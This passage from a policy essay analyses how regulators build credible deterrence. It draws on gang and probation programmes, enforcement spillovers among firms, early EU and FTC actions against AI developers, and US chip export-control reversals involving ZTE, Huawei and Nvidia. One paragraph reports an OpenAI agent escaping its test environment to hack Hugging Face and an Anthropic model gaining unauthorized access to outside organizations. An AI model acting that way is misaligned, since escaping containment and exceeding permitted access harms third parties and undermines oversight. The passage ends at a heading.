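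A regulator with only a few targets should be more careful about threatening more developers than it can punish. Suppose it can punish two developers and threatens five, each of which independently has a 60% chance of giving in. It expects two refusals, but there is a 32% chance of three or more. It would then have to leave at least one refusal unpunished, and everyone who had read the list of threatened developers would know that the threat had been a bluff.

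### Street gangs in Boston and elsewhere

The best-known attempt at focused deterrence is Operation Ceasefire, which began in Boston in the mid-1990s. Police, prosecutors, clergy and social workers met gang members and told them that the shooting had to stop. If any member of a gang killed someone, the authorities would go after the whole gang for every offence they could find. Members who wanted to leave could get help with jobs and other services. Kapon and colleagues see this as a priority list in which the next gang to kill goes to the top, so no gang wants to be the first to kill.

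*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reports that youth homicides in Boston fell by 63%. The evaluation compared Boston with 39 other American cities and 29 in New England, and adjusted for trends in employment, population and other crime. But Boston wasn't chosen at random, and youth violence was changing quickly in many cities. A committee of the US National Research Council found the link between Ceasefire and the decline compelling, but thought it was difficult to say how much of the decline the programme had caused.

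When Boston revived Ceasefire in the mid-2000s, researchers matched the 19 gangs that the programme targeted with similar gangs that it did not. Shootings involving the targeted gangs fell by 31% relative to the others. This is about half the earlier figure, but more believable because the comparison was better. Shootings also fell by 24% among untargeted gangs that were allies or rivals of the targeted ones. These gangs may have learned from what happened to the targeted gangs, or they may have had fewer attacks to avenge.

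Braga and colleagues reviewed 24 evaluations, none of them randomized. Nineteen reported at least one significant fall in crime. The weaker studies, which had poorly matched comparison groups, reported an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of how much results ordinarily vary), compared with 0.19 in studies with well-matched groups. Programmes aimed at gangs had much larger effects than those aimed at drug markets. One of the drug programmes was in High Point, North Carolina, which Kleiman had cited as proof that the theory could work. Violent crime there fell by 14%.

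*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) extends the earlier review to 50 evaluations, nine of them randomized. The average reduction in crime was 23% overall and 16% in the randomized trials. The effect is probably real, since it also appears in the randomized trials, but it is far from the near-total compliance in the capacity model.

Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026) are less convinced. In *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*, they criticize the studies in the 2019 review for their small samples and for the timing of the programmes. Cities tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high, and it would often have fallen anyway. Brennan and colleagues are running a randomized trial with 2,976 people in five English cities, but their interim report has no results on crime. The trial is large enough to detect a 20% fall in violent offences,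 so it could miss an effect as small as the 16% found in the newer review.

Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* that shootings and homicides in the first Baltimore police district to adopt focused deterrence fell by about a third within 18 months, relative to comparable neighbourhoods. Total arrests stayed flat while arrests for serious violence rose sharply. This fits the capacity model well, since the city got its results by redirecting enforcement rather than increasing it. However, Kapustin and colleagues could not attribute most of the decline to any single mechanism, and they list social services and the removal of violent people from the streets as possible mechanisms alongside deterrence. The city's homicide rate fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, but homicide was also falling nationally. Opsal (2026) reports in *Leading Scholars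 Identify Likely Drivers of the Historic U.S. Homicide Decline* that a two-day meeting of experts found no dominant explanation for the national decline.

### Probationers in Hawaii and four other places

Kleiman's other example of the theory in practice was HOPE, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement. A judge warned people on probation, many of them drug users, that every failed drug test or missed appointment would lead almost immediately to a short jail stay. An early study in Hawaii had good results, and the idea spread quickly. By 2015, similar programmes had started in 28 states, according to the National Institute of Justice. Cullen, Manchak and Duriez (2014), in *Before Adopting Project HOPE, Read the Warning Label*, had cautioned that HOPE was promising but unproven.

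Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce the results in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*. They randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or to ordinary probation. Both groups were arrested at similar rates. In two of the four sites, courts revoked the probation of more people on HOPE, and the drug tests and warrants cost extra. The paper concludes that HOPE is unlikely to give better results at lower cost for most moderate- and high-risk probationers. *Decide Your Time* (O'Connell, Brent and Visher, 2016), a trial with 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware, had similarly disappointing results.

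This seriously weakens the claim that swift and certain punishment is enough to control offending. In the capacity model, punishment becomes rarer as people learn to avoid it, but at two of the HOPE sites, closer supervision led to more punishment. Drug users may respond less to risk than the model assumes, and an AI company with a compliance department is likely to respond more.

Gang programmes may do better partly because gangs fear one another. Braga and colleagues suggest that a gang finds it easier to put its guns away when it knows its enemies face the same threat. AI companies in a race have a similar problem, because each may be willing to test its models more slowly, but only if its closest competitor must do the same. A regulator with enough capacity should therefore name close rivals together.

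### Which developers to name first

Kapon and colleagues have a formula for ranking taxpayers that a regulator could adapt. It divides the amount the city can expect to collect voluntarily by the capacity it can expect to use on someone who refuses. For AI developers, the first part would be the harm that a violation would do, multiplied by the chance that the developer complies when threatened. The second would be the chance that it refuses, multiplied by the investigator-years that a case would take. Here are three invented developers:

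| Developer | Harm from a violation | Chance it complies if named | Investigator-years for a case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized company | $60 million | 90% | 1 | 540 |
| Leading company | $200 million | 70% | 3 | 156 |
| Open-weight group abroad | $100 million | 20% | 2 | 13 |

The mid-sized company comes first, although its violation would do the least harm, because the threat will probably work and leave the investigators free for the next case. The open-weight group comes last because it would probably ignore the threat and keep the investigators busy for two years. A regulator would do better to try to limit the group's supply of chips.

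Lemos and Stein (2010) recommend going after the worst violations first. The worst violators then scale back to avoid being targeted, which exposes those just below them and makes them scale back too. They call this a "cascaded retreat". A regulator could announce that it will always start with the largest unlicensed training run of the year. It would not need to name any company in advance, and every company would have a reason to keep its runs smaller than the others'. The regulator would need to know how large each run is. This approach may also leave many smaller violations in place, which is acceptable only if harm rises steeply with size.

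Neither ranking suits a project that could make its owner impossible to punish, so governments would have to keep some capacity in reserve for such a project.

### What to tell them and what help to offer

Kleiman stressed that a threat cannot deter someone who is unaware of it. So the regulator should tell the named developer exactly what it must stop doing, by what date, and what will happen otherwise. A public deadline makes the threat more believable, because everyone can see if the regulator fails to act. A regulator that can punish only two of the ten developers is bluffing most of them if it sends stern letters to all ten.

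The regulator has to be more careful about what it tells the other developers. The Lima trial gives reason to think that people relax when they learn they are a low priority. Instead of publishing a full ranking, the regulator could say that the rule applies to everyone and that anyone who breaks it may move to the top of the list. This loses some of the theoretical benefit of a complete order, but in Lima most of the practical benefit came from the top of the list.

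Help mattered in Boston because a young man who leaves a gang needs an income. In the English trial, only 29% of those who received the programme accepted the support. AI companies instead need to know what the rules mean and how long approval will take. The regulator could offer a dedicated official for each licence application, free use of a government testing laboratory and a firm date for a decision. This help could remove much of a smaller developer's reason to break the rule.

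Police in Boston could punish gang members quickly for something other than a shooting, because they were often on probation, had outstanding warrants or sold drugs. AI regulators usually lack this advantage. A large AI company commits few minor offences that regulators could punish instead, and its lawyers can delay a fine for years while the case ties up investigators. Powers that take effect at once, such as suspending a licence while the company appeals, would therefore help this strategy more than a larger fine after a long trial.

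## What other firms learn when a regulator punishes one

Focused deterrence works mainly on the offenders a regulator names, but a regulator that fines one company also hopes to influence companies it never contacts. Economists have measured this effect among American factories and Austrian television owners. These cases resemble AI regulation more than wars or street gangs do, because in each a single authority enforces one rule on many firms or households.

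### Fines at paper mills

Large American pulp and paper mills have to report every month how much waste they discharge into rivers. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 of these mills under 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996. The records show 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

In the year after a fine, mills in the same state were about 64% less likely to break their limits than the model predicts they would have been without the fine. Including any extra effect on the fined mill itself raised the reduction only to 67%, so the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one.

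Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill doesn't know how willing its regulator is to issue fines, so it watches what happens to other mills. It gives recent cases more weight because the regulator's attitude may have changed since the older ones. By the second year the estimated reduction had fallen to 27%, which was not statistically significant.

Only eight of the 23 authorities issued any fines, so the estimate depends on few cases. Some fines may also have been part of a wider crackdown that would have deterred mills anyway. Shimshack and Ward allowed for inspections and formal warnings, but they could not observe informal pressure, such as phone calls from a new director. They also assumed that mills respond only to their own regulator, so the study does not show how a mill reacts to a fine in another state.

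### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it adopted a general policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), a cutoff it did not announce. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared workplaces near offenders whose penalties fell just above the cutoff with workplaces near offenders whose penalties fell just below it. Both groups of offenders faced almost the same penalties, so the comparison separates the effect of publicity from the effect of punishment.

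An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), found that a press release reduced violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres by 73%, from about 2.4 per inspection to 0.6. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports reductions of about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50. Workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance. According to the published paper, OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. The earlier version, which ignored workplaces more than 5 kilometres away, put the number at 40 or more.

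Johnson thinks companies mostly feared for their own reputations with their workers, so their response doesn't necessarily mean that they came to see OSHA as tougher. Violations fell sharply where unions were strong and did not fall where unions were weak, although OSHA enforced the same rules in both. Companies also did not concentrate on fixing the kinds of violation that the press release described, as they might have if they expected OSHA to look for those next. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

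The improvement also lasted at least three years, much longer than the effect of a fine on paper mills, possibly because a guardrail stays in place after its owner has forgotten the news story. A mill that complies by supervising its equipment more closely can relax as soon as the danger seems to have passed.

The result suggests that an AI regulator could deter other companies by publishing violations, even when the penalties are small, provided that someone else can harm a careless company. Researchers who can easily find another job, or business customers who can switch to another model, might play the role unions played here.

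### Neighbours who warn one another

In 2005, Austrian households with a television or radio had to pay a fee of more than €200 a year, and about 94% were registered to pay it. Inspectors in ordinary clothes visited suspected evaders without warning. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2009) studied the effect of these visits in 1,275 municipalities over the winter of 2005–06.

Inspectors tend to go where evasion is common, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. Rincke and Traxler used snowfall to solve this problem. The inspectors earned €20 for each household they registered and paid their own travel costs, so in heavy snow they avoided mountain roads and worked in the valleys. Snowfall therefore changed the number of visits for reasons unrelated to evasion. For every three households the inspectors caught, about one more registered without a visit. Nobody had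 announced the inspections, so the news probably spread by conversation.

Inspections in one month had no detectable effect on registrations in the next. This suggests that people responded to the news quickly, but not that its effect wore off, since households that register usually keep paying.

Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, ran an experiment with more than 50,000 suspected evaders of the same fee. The authority sent letters to a randomly chosen 95% of them. Within 50 days, 7.7% of those who received a letter had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who received none.

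Drago, Mengel and Traxler (2019), in *Compliance Behavior in Networks*, then looked at people living near the recipients. They treated households within 50 metres of each other as linked. They found that each extra threatening letter sent into a group of linked households made each evader outside the experiment 7 percentage points more likely to start paying. Counting these neighbours roughly doubled the effect of the letters. The effect on neighbours disappeared when the links were extended beyond 500 metres. In a separate survey, almost two thirds of people said they would warn a neighbour if they received a letter suggesting an inspection was coming.

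Letters also affected neighbours less when many letters went to the same small area, because fewer other households heard about them. A regulator faces a similar choice. Concentrating threats on a few close rivals makes each threat more credible, but news of the cases may reach more of the industry if they come from different parts of it, such as a chatbot company, a cloud provider and an open-weight group.

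### Warnings and violations that go unpunished

The authorities in the paper-mill study also took 44 formal actions without a fine, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance. Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect from these on the mills that received them or on other mills. They might have missed a small effect, but they did detect a large effect from only 24 fines.

The Austrian letters did work, but the authority had inspectors to follow them up and could seek fines of up to €2,180. Some letters included an extra paragraph that stressed the risk of an inspection and the legal consequences. That paragraph raised registrations by a further percentage point overall, but had no effect on people who did not face a real sanction. Fellner and colleagues had not changed anyone's actual risk, so the paragraph probably worked by drawing attention to an existing one. None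 of these studies followed an authority that kept sending warnings without acting on them, though the paper-mill result suggests that such warnings would achieve little.

The studies also don't measure the effect that worried Schelling, which is what others learn when a deterrer backs down. Bayes' rule suggests that this depends on how often they expected punishment in the first place. Suppose mills think their regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining 10% of violations, or lax, fining 1%. Their estimate of the chance of a fine then changes as follows:

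| What the mills have just seen | Chance they give of a fine for the next violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.5% |
| One violation fined | 9.2% |
| One violation unpunished | 5.3% |

When fines are rare, observers learn a lot from one fine and almost nothing from one unpunished violation. The opposite was true of the deterrer that always punished if it was tough, because a single retreat proved that it was weak. A regulator that publicly promises to punish the next violation moves closer to that deterrer's position, and has much more to lose if it then does nothing.

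### Why firms seem to respond more than states

After a state yielded in a dispute, states it had not yielded to became about 60% more likely to challenge it. The paper-mill estimate implies that mills were nearly three times as likely to break the rules without a recent fine as with one. The comparison is rough because the first figure concerns retreats and the second concerns punishments, but there are good reasons to expect firms to learn more from one another's cases than states do.

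Every month, a mill manager decides how carefully to run the plant, under the same law and regulator as the mill down the river. A fine also comes with a name, an amount and a stated reason, whereas people still argue about whether Obama backed down in Syria. Firms usually have less at stake than governments, so a small change in the expected fine may persuade a manager to repair the mill's filters, while a government will rarely start a war because its opinion of a rival has changed slightly.

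### Why AI developers may respond less

There are few leading AI companies, so few firms can learn from each punishment. Suppose a fine lowers every other firm's yearly chance of a violation from 5% to 1.8%, a reduction of 64%. It would prevent an average of 6.4 violations a year among 200 other firms, but only 0.16 among five. That could still justify the fine if a single violation might do enormous harm, but the regulator can't count on the many small improvements that made fines so effective among paper mills.

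Large AI companies also have political connections. If a regulator fines a company after it quarrels with the government, competitors may learn to stay on good terms with ministers rather than to obey the rule. The regulator can reduce this risk by explaining each decision and by punishing a well-connected company early.

The most serious difficulty is how much developers can gain by breaking a rule. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. If breaking a rule would let that company release a model early and earn €500 million, the fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum penalty was above 83%. Seeing a competitor fined might raise its estimate from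 20% to 40%, which would be a big change in the regulator's reputation but wouldn't change what the company does.

The power to take a model off the market is more useful here, because it removes the gain. Publicity may add less than it did for OSHA, because leading AI companies' safety failures often make the news before any regulator acts. OSHA's press releases revealed problems at workplaces that newspapers had mostly ignored.

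### Reputations in the making

Regulators in Europe and the United States began to build a track record with AI developers in 2026. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

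In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

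These steps are requests and warnings, which had no detectable effect on paper mills unless a fine followed. Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. If the Commission drops the matter for that reason, other developers will learn about a gap in the law but little about the Commission's resolve, though some may find the gap as useful to them as a lack of resolve.

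The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer-protection law to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Axios reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The timing may have made that demand more painful for Anthropic, much as unions made OSHA's press releases more painful for employers.

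Other developers can already see that a publicized safety incident may bring a long and expensive investigation, but not yet whether it will end in a penalty. They have reason to judge each authority separately, since the FTC's conduct reveals little about how the AI Office or the officials who impose export-control penalties will act.

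## Export-control reversals and firms' beliefs, from ZTE to Nvidia

The AI Office and the FTC have only begun to build a record with AI developers, but the US Commerce Department has been threatening technology companies for years. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign companies may buy advanced American chips. Several times BIS has imposed a severe restriction and then lifted it within months, while other companies watched. Its record is probably the closest thing AI has to a real test of Schelling's argument.

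### ZTE's 89 days without American parts

BIS has two main ways to punish a particular company. If it puts the company on the Entity List, exporters need a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules. A denial order is harsher, because it bars the company from any transaction under those rules and makes it illegal for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with it.

In March 2016 BIS put ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List for shipping American technology to Iran. A year later ZTE settled and agreed to pay $892 million at once, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). BIS suspended another $300 million and a denial order for seven years, and could activate the order if ZTE broke the terms. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said, "We are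 putting the world on notice: the games are over."

ZTE had also promised to discipline the employees responsible. When BIS asked for proof in February 2018, the company admitted that two of its letters about 39 employees contained false statements. It had in fact paid full bonuses to staff who had broken the law. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) called this a regulatory action, "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

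American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. Within weeks ZTE announced that it was shutting down (Fortune, 2018). On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because too many people in China had lost their jobs. The next day he linked the matter to the trade deal he was negotiating with China.

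ZTE signed a new settlement in June. It paid $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior leadership, and accepted, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The BIS *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began. BIS kept a suspended denial order for another ten years, and Ross said the government could still "shut them down again".

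### What other companies could learn from the settlement

A company that watched this had several possible explanations to choose from, and each gave it a different reason to hope for leniency.

| If the company thinks that | It should expect |
|---|---|
| The government lacked resolve | Retreats in other cases too |
| The government was willing to sell an exemption | A large payment in place of a ban |
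| The government's interests had changed | Firmness again if they change back |
| The ban became part of a bargain with China | Leniency for companies that Beijing will bargain for |

The size of ZTE's penalties alone does not suggest weak enforcement. By July 2018, ZTE had paid or set aside about $2.3 billion, while its illegal business had brought in "hundreds of millions of dollars" in Iranian contracts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) called the new terms the harshest the department had ever imposed in such a case.

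But the ban, unlike the payment, could have destroyed ZTE. If a company worth $20 billion could gain $500 million by breaking the rules, a 2.5% chance of closure would be enough to deter it. If it expected to settle for $1.9 billion instead, the chance of being punished would have to be above 26%. Other companies could therefore become harder to deter even if they still expected BIS to catch and punish them.

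Trump's statements best fit the explanation that he rescued ZTE as part of a bargain with China. Rediff's *Chinese company ZTE agrees to pay $1 billion fine to US* (2018), which reprints a Washington Post report, describes ZTE as a major employer and a star of China's technology industry, and notes that Beijing had complained about the ban. A large Chinese company might reasonably have hoped for similar help. A small electronics reseller in Dubai should have learned little from ZTE's rescue, because it had no government that would trade anything for its survival.

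The case also showed that the president could overrule BIS. BIS officials had activated the ban, the president had reversed it, and members of Congress from both parties wanted it restored, according to the law firm alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018). A company could conclude that the officials were resolute but the president was not. It would then have reason to obey BIS in small cases that no president would hear about, and to expect more room to negotiate in large ones.

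### Huawei's temporary licences

BIS put Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, on the Entity List in May 2019, along with 68 of its affiliates. Within days it issued a 90-day licence that let American companies continue to support Huawei's existing networks and phones. It renewed the licence several times before letting it expire in August 2020. Trump said Huawei could be part of a trade deal, and in June 2019 he said American companies could sell to it again.

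In May and August 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made for the company with American technology, so anyone who had expected a reversal like ZTE's was wrong. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

The temporary licences were poor evidence of weak resolve, because they mainly protected parties other than Huawei, such as some rural American phone companies that ran their networks on Huawei equipment and could not replace it immediately. But the slow tightening gave Huawei time to prepare. Its inventories grew by 73% during 2019, and the May 2020 rule gave its suppliers 120 days to finish orders already in production. A deterrer that delays for good reasons can keep its reputation for resolve and still lose much of the punishment's effect.

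### Chip rules and redesigned chips

In 2022 BIS began to restrict a whole class of AI chips instead of individual buyers.

| Date | American decision | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of the A100 and H100 to China | Sells the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Designs the H20, which has much less computing power |
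| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Takes a $4.5 billion charge |
| July–August 2025 | Promises licences for the H20, then asks for 15% of the revenue | Applies to resume sales |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% | Applies for licences |

Designing a product to fit just under a limit is legal, so the A800 was not a violation that BIS let pass. The government took a year to respond, which a company could attribute to slow rule-making as easily as to weak resolve.

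After the 2023 rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made a more specific threat. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that let China do AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia sold the H20 in China throughout 2024, and the government did not restrict it until the next administration. Nvidia's competitors could have concluded that Raimondo had been bluffing. But like Obama over Syria, she had not said exactly what would cross the line, so she could have replied that the H20 was too weak to count.

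In April 2025, the government stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. From Nvidia's position, this looked much like a broken assurance. The government could answer that it had never promised to keep the limit where it was, and that Chinese developers had since shown how much they could do with chips like the H20.

### Paying for permission

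In April 2025 Nvidia told investors the government had said that the licence requirement for the H20 would last "for the indefinite future". It lasted three months in practice. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. In December he agreed to sales of the H200 in return for 25%.

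The payments suggest that the government would relax its controls for money. If it charged every company the same published rate, the payment would work like an export tax, and companies would learn little about its resolve. A rate that a chief executive can negotiate down from 20% to 15% gives every other company a reason to ask for its own terms. It also favours companies with political contacts. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the hearing in December 2026 that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago. A company without such access might expect less favourable treatment, although neither fact shows that money influenced a licence.

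There is also good evidence of a bargain with China. In April 2025 China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and motors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 decision was part of an agreement on rare earths. Press would probably say that the United States gave way because China had gained the power to hurt it. If so, a chip reseller in a country without that power would be unwise to expect the same leniency.

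The H200 approval is harder to explain as a previously agreed concession, because it allowed a much better chip than the one the government had blocked eight months earlier. Some officials had evidently changed their minds about whether selling such chips to China was a threat at all. That change is weak evidence of whether the government would punish someone who broke the remaining rules.

### What companies did with their money

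Executives rarely say in public whether they believe a threat, but they reveal something about it when they buy, sell and invest.

Investors took the ZTE ban seriously. Shares in Acacia Communications, an American supplier that earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, fell by 36% in a day. Nvidia's shares fell by about 7% in April when it disclosed the H20 restriction, although the whole market fell that day. They rose by 4% in July when it announced the reversal, which suggests that investors had not been confident in April that the government would reverse the restriction by then.

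Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. The $4.5 billion charge was mostly for H20 stock and orders that Nvidia no longer expected to use. Accounting rules may have left it little choice, since it would have struggled to justify assuming a reversal to its auditors. Its forecast after the reversal is better evidence. In August 2025, although the government had promised licences, Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter. It evidently did not consider the promise a safe basis for planning, partly because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

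Chinese buyers also behaved as if they expected tighter rules. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. BIS restricted the A800 two months later. Huawei's growing inventories fit the same pattern. This is fairly strong evidence that the rescue of ZTE did not convince Chinese companies that American threats were empty. It doesn't show how long they expected restrictions to last, because a company would also stockpile chips to survive a short ban.

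Lawyers did not conclude from the reversals that exporters could ignore the rules either. The JD Supra alert on ZTE advised exporters to be vigilant because restrictions "may occur at any time". When BIS issued another rule in November 2026, Morrison Foerster told clients in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that parts of it were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. Such alerts would lead clients to see American policy as unpredictable rather than weak.

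None of this rules out an effect on beliefs. Companies might have stockpiled more, or sold fewer redesigned chips, if BIS had never backed down. Peterson found that governments resisted American sanction threats more often when the United States had recently backed down, but nobody has run a similar test on chip companies.

### Leverage, dependence and waiting

Officials have defended the reversals in two ways. They argued that the ZTE ban and the H20 restriction gave the United States something to trade, and that a restriction a government can never lift is useless in a negotiation. They also argued that Chinese developers who keep buying American chips will keep writing software for them and so remain dependent on American suppliers. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026)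 makes the milder argument that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

Research on sanctions supports the bargaining defence. Rosenberg and Tama (2019) argue in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* that sanctions need a credible threat and an equally credible promise to lift them. They thought the United States had more trouble making the promise credible. It had reimposed sanctions on Iran and Cuba after lifting them by agreement, and in 2018 the Treasury removed only 52 names from its sanctions list, compared with 388 the year before. By that standard the ZTE settlement went well, because the company met the published terms and BIS lifted the ban five weeks after they were agreed.

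ZTE learned the settlement terms only after the ban had nearly put it out of business, so other companies could easily see the settlement as a retreat by the US government. Publishing the terms in advance would have avoided this, but it would also have shown companies that they could survive a ban.

Critics argue that the reversals taught companies to wait. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it in November 2026 and acknowledged that it "has never been enforced". Companies that had spent money preparing for the rule would have done better to do nothing.

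Waiting can also serve the aim of keeping China dependent. Suppose the United States bans a chip that a Chinese cloud company uses. Moving the company's software to Chinese chips would cost $200 million. Waiting six months to see whether the ban ends would cost $60 million in delayed work, and if the ban stayed, the company would then have to move anyway. If p is the chance that the ban ends, waiting is cheaper when

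$60 million + (1 − p) × $200 million < $200 million, so p > 0.3

A company that remembers the H20 may well put the chance of a reversal above 30% and keep its American software. But if it also sees an even chance that the United States will ban the chip again soon after a reversal, forcing it to move anyway, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a reversal is above 60%. Repeated reversals in both directions therefore encourage the company to leave American software, even though a single reversal encourages it to wait.

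Events in China fit both halves of this. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and in 2025 Chinese officials told large technology companies to avoid the H20 and another Nvidia chip. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. Yet when the United States allowed H200 exports to China, companies applied to send millions of chips there. Beijing had also wanted its own chip industry long before the ZTE ban, so American unpredictability can explain only part of China's shift away from American chips.

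### What the licensing records showed

In November 2026, companies got an unusual look at how BIS had applied the H200 policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

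EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips reached China. BIS approved only about 26% of what companies requested. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

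How BIS made the decisions may matter more to other companies than the total. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, report that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. If these accounts are right, a chip company could reasonably conclude that a licensing officer's objection was not final. But the company still needed a licence, and it had learned nothing about what would happen if it shipped chips without one.

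### The rule of 19 November

On the day the committee published its figures, BIS put a much stricter rule into effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives these companies a large amount of computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

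A company that has watched export controls since 2018 could doubt that the remote-access rule will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it shortly before Trump met Xi, so it might be another control to trade away. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. More determined officials could have taken over the policy, in which case Commerce's earlier reversals are a poor guide to what happens next.

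Trump added to the uncertainty a day later. EconoTimes reports that he said the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them there. He gave no details and said he had not told his own officials. But the published rule lets companies apply for licences case by case. A data-centre operator can plan around a 90-day deadline and a numerical limit, but it can hardly plan for an unspecified penalty for something the rule permits.

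Congress may make the policy harder to reverse. AP reports that two bills that would add controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. Miller's work on nuclear sanctions gives some reason to expect a law to be more credible than an order the president can drop in a trade negotiation. A law would also leave the president less to offer China.

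### Fear of prosecution and doubts about policy

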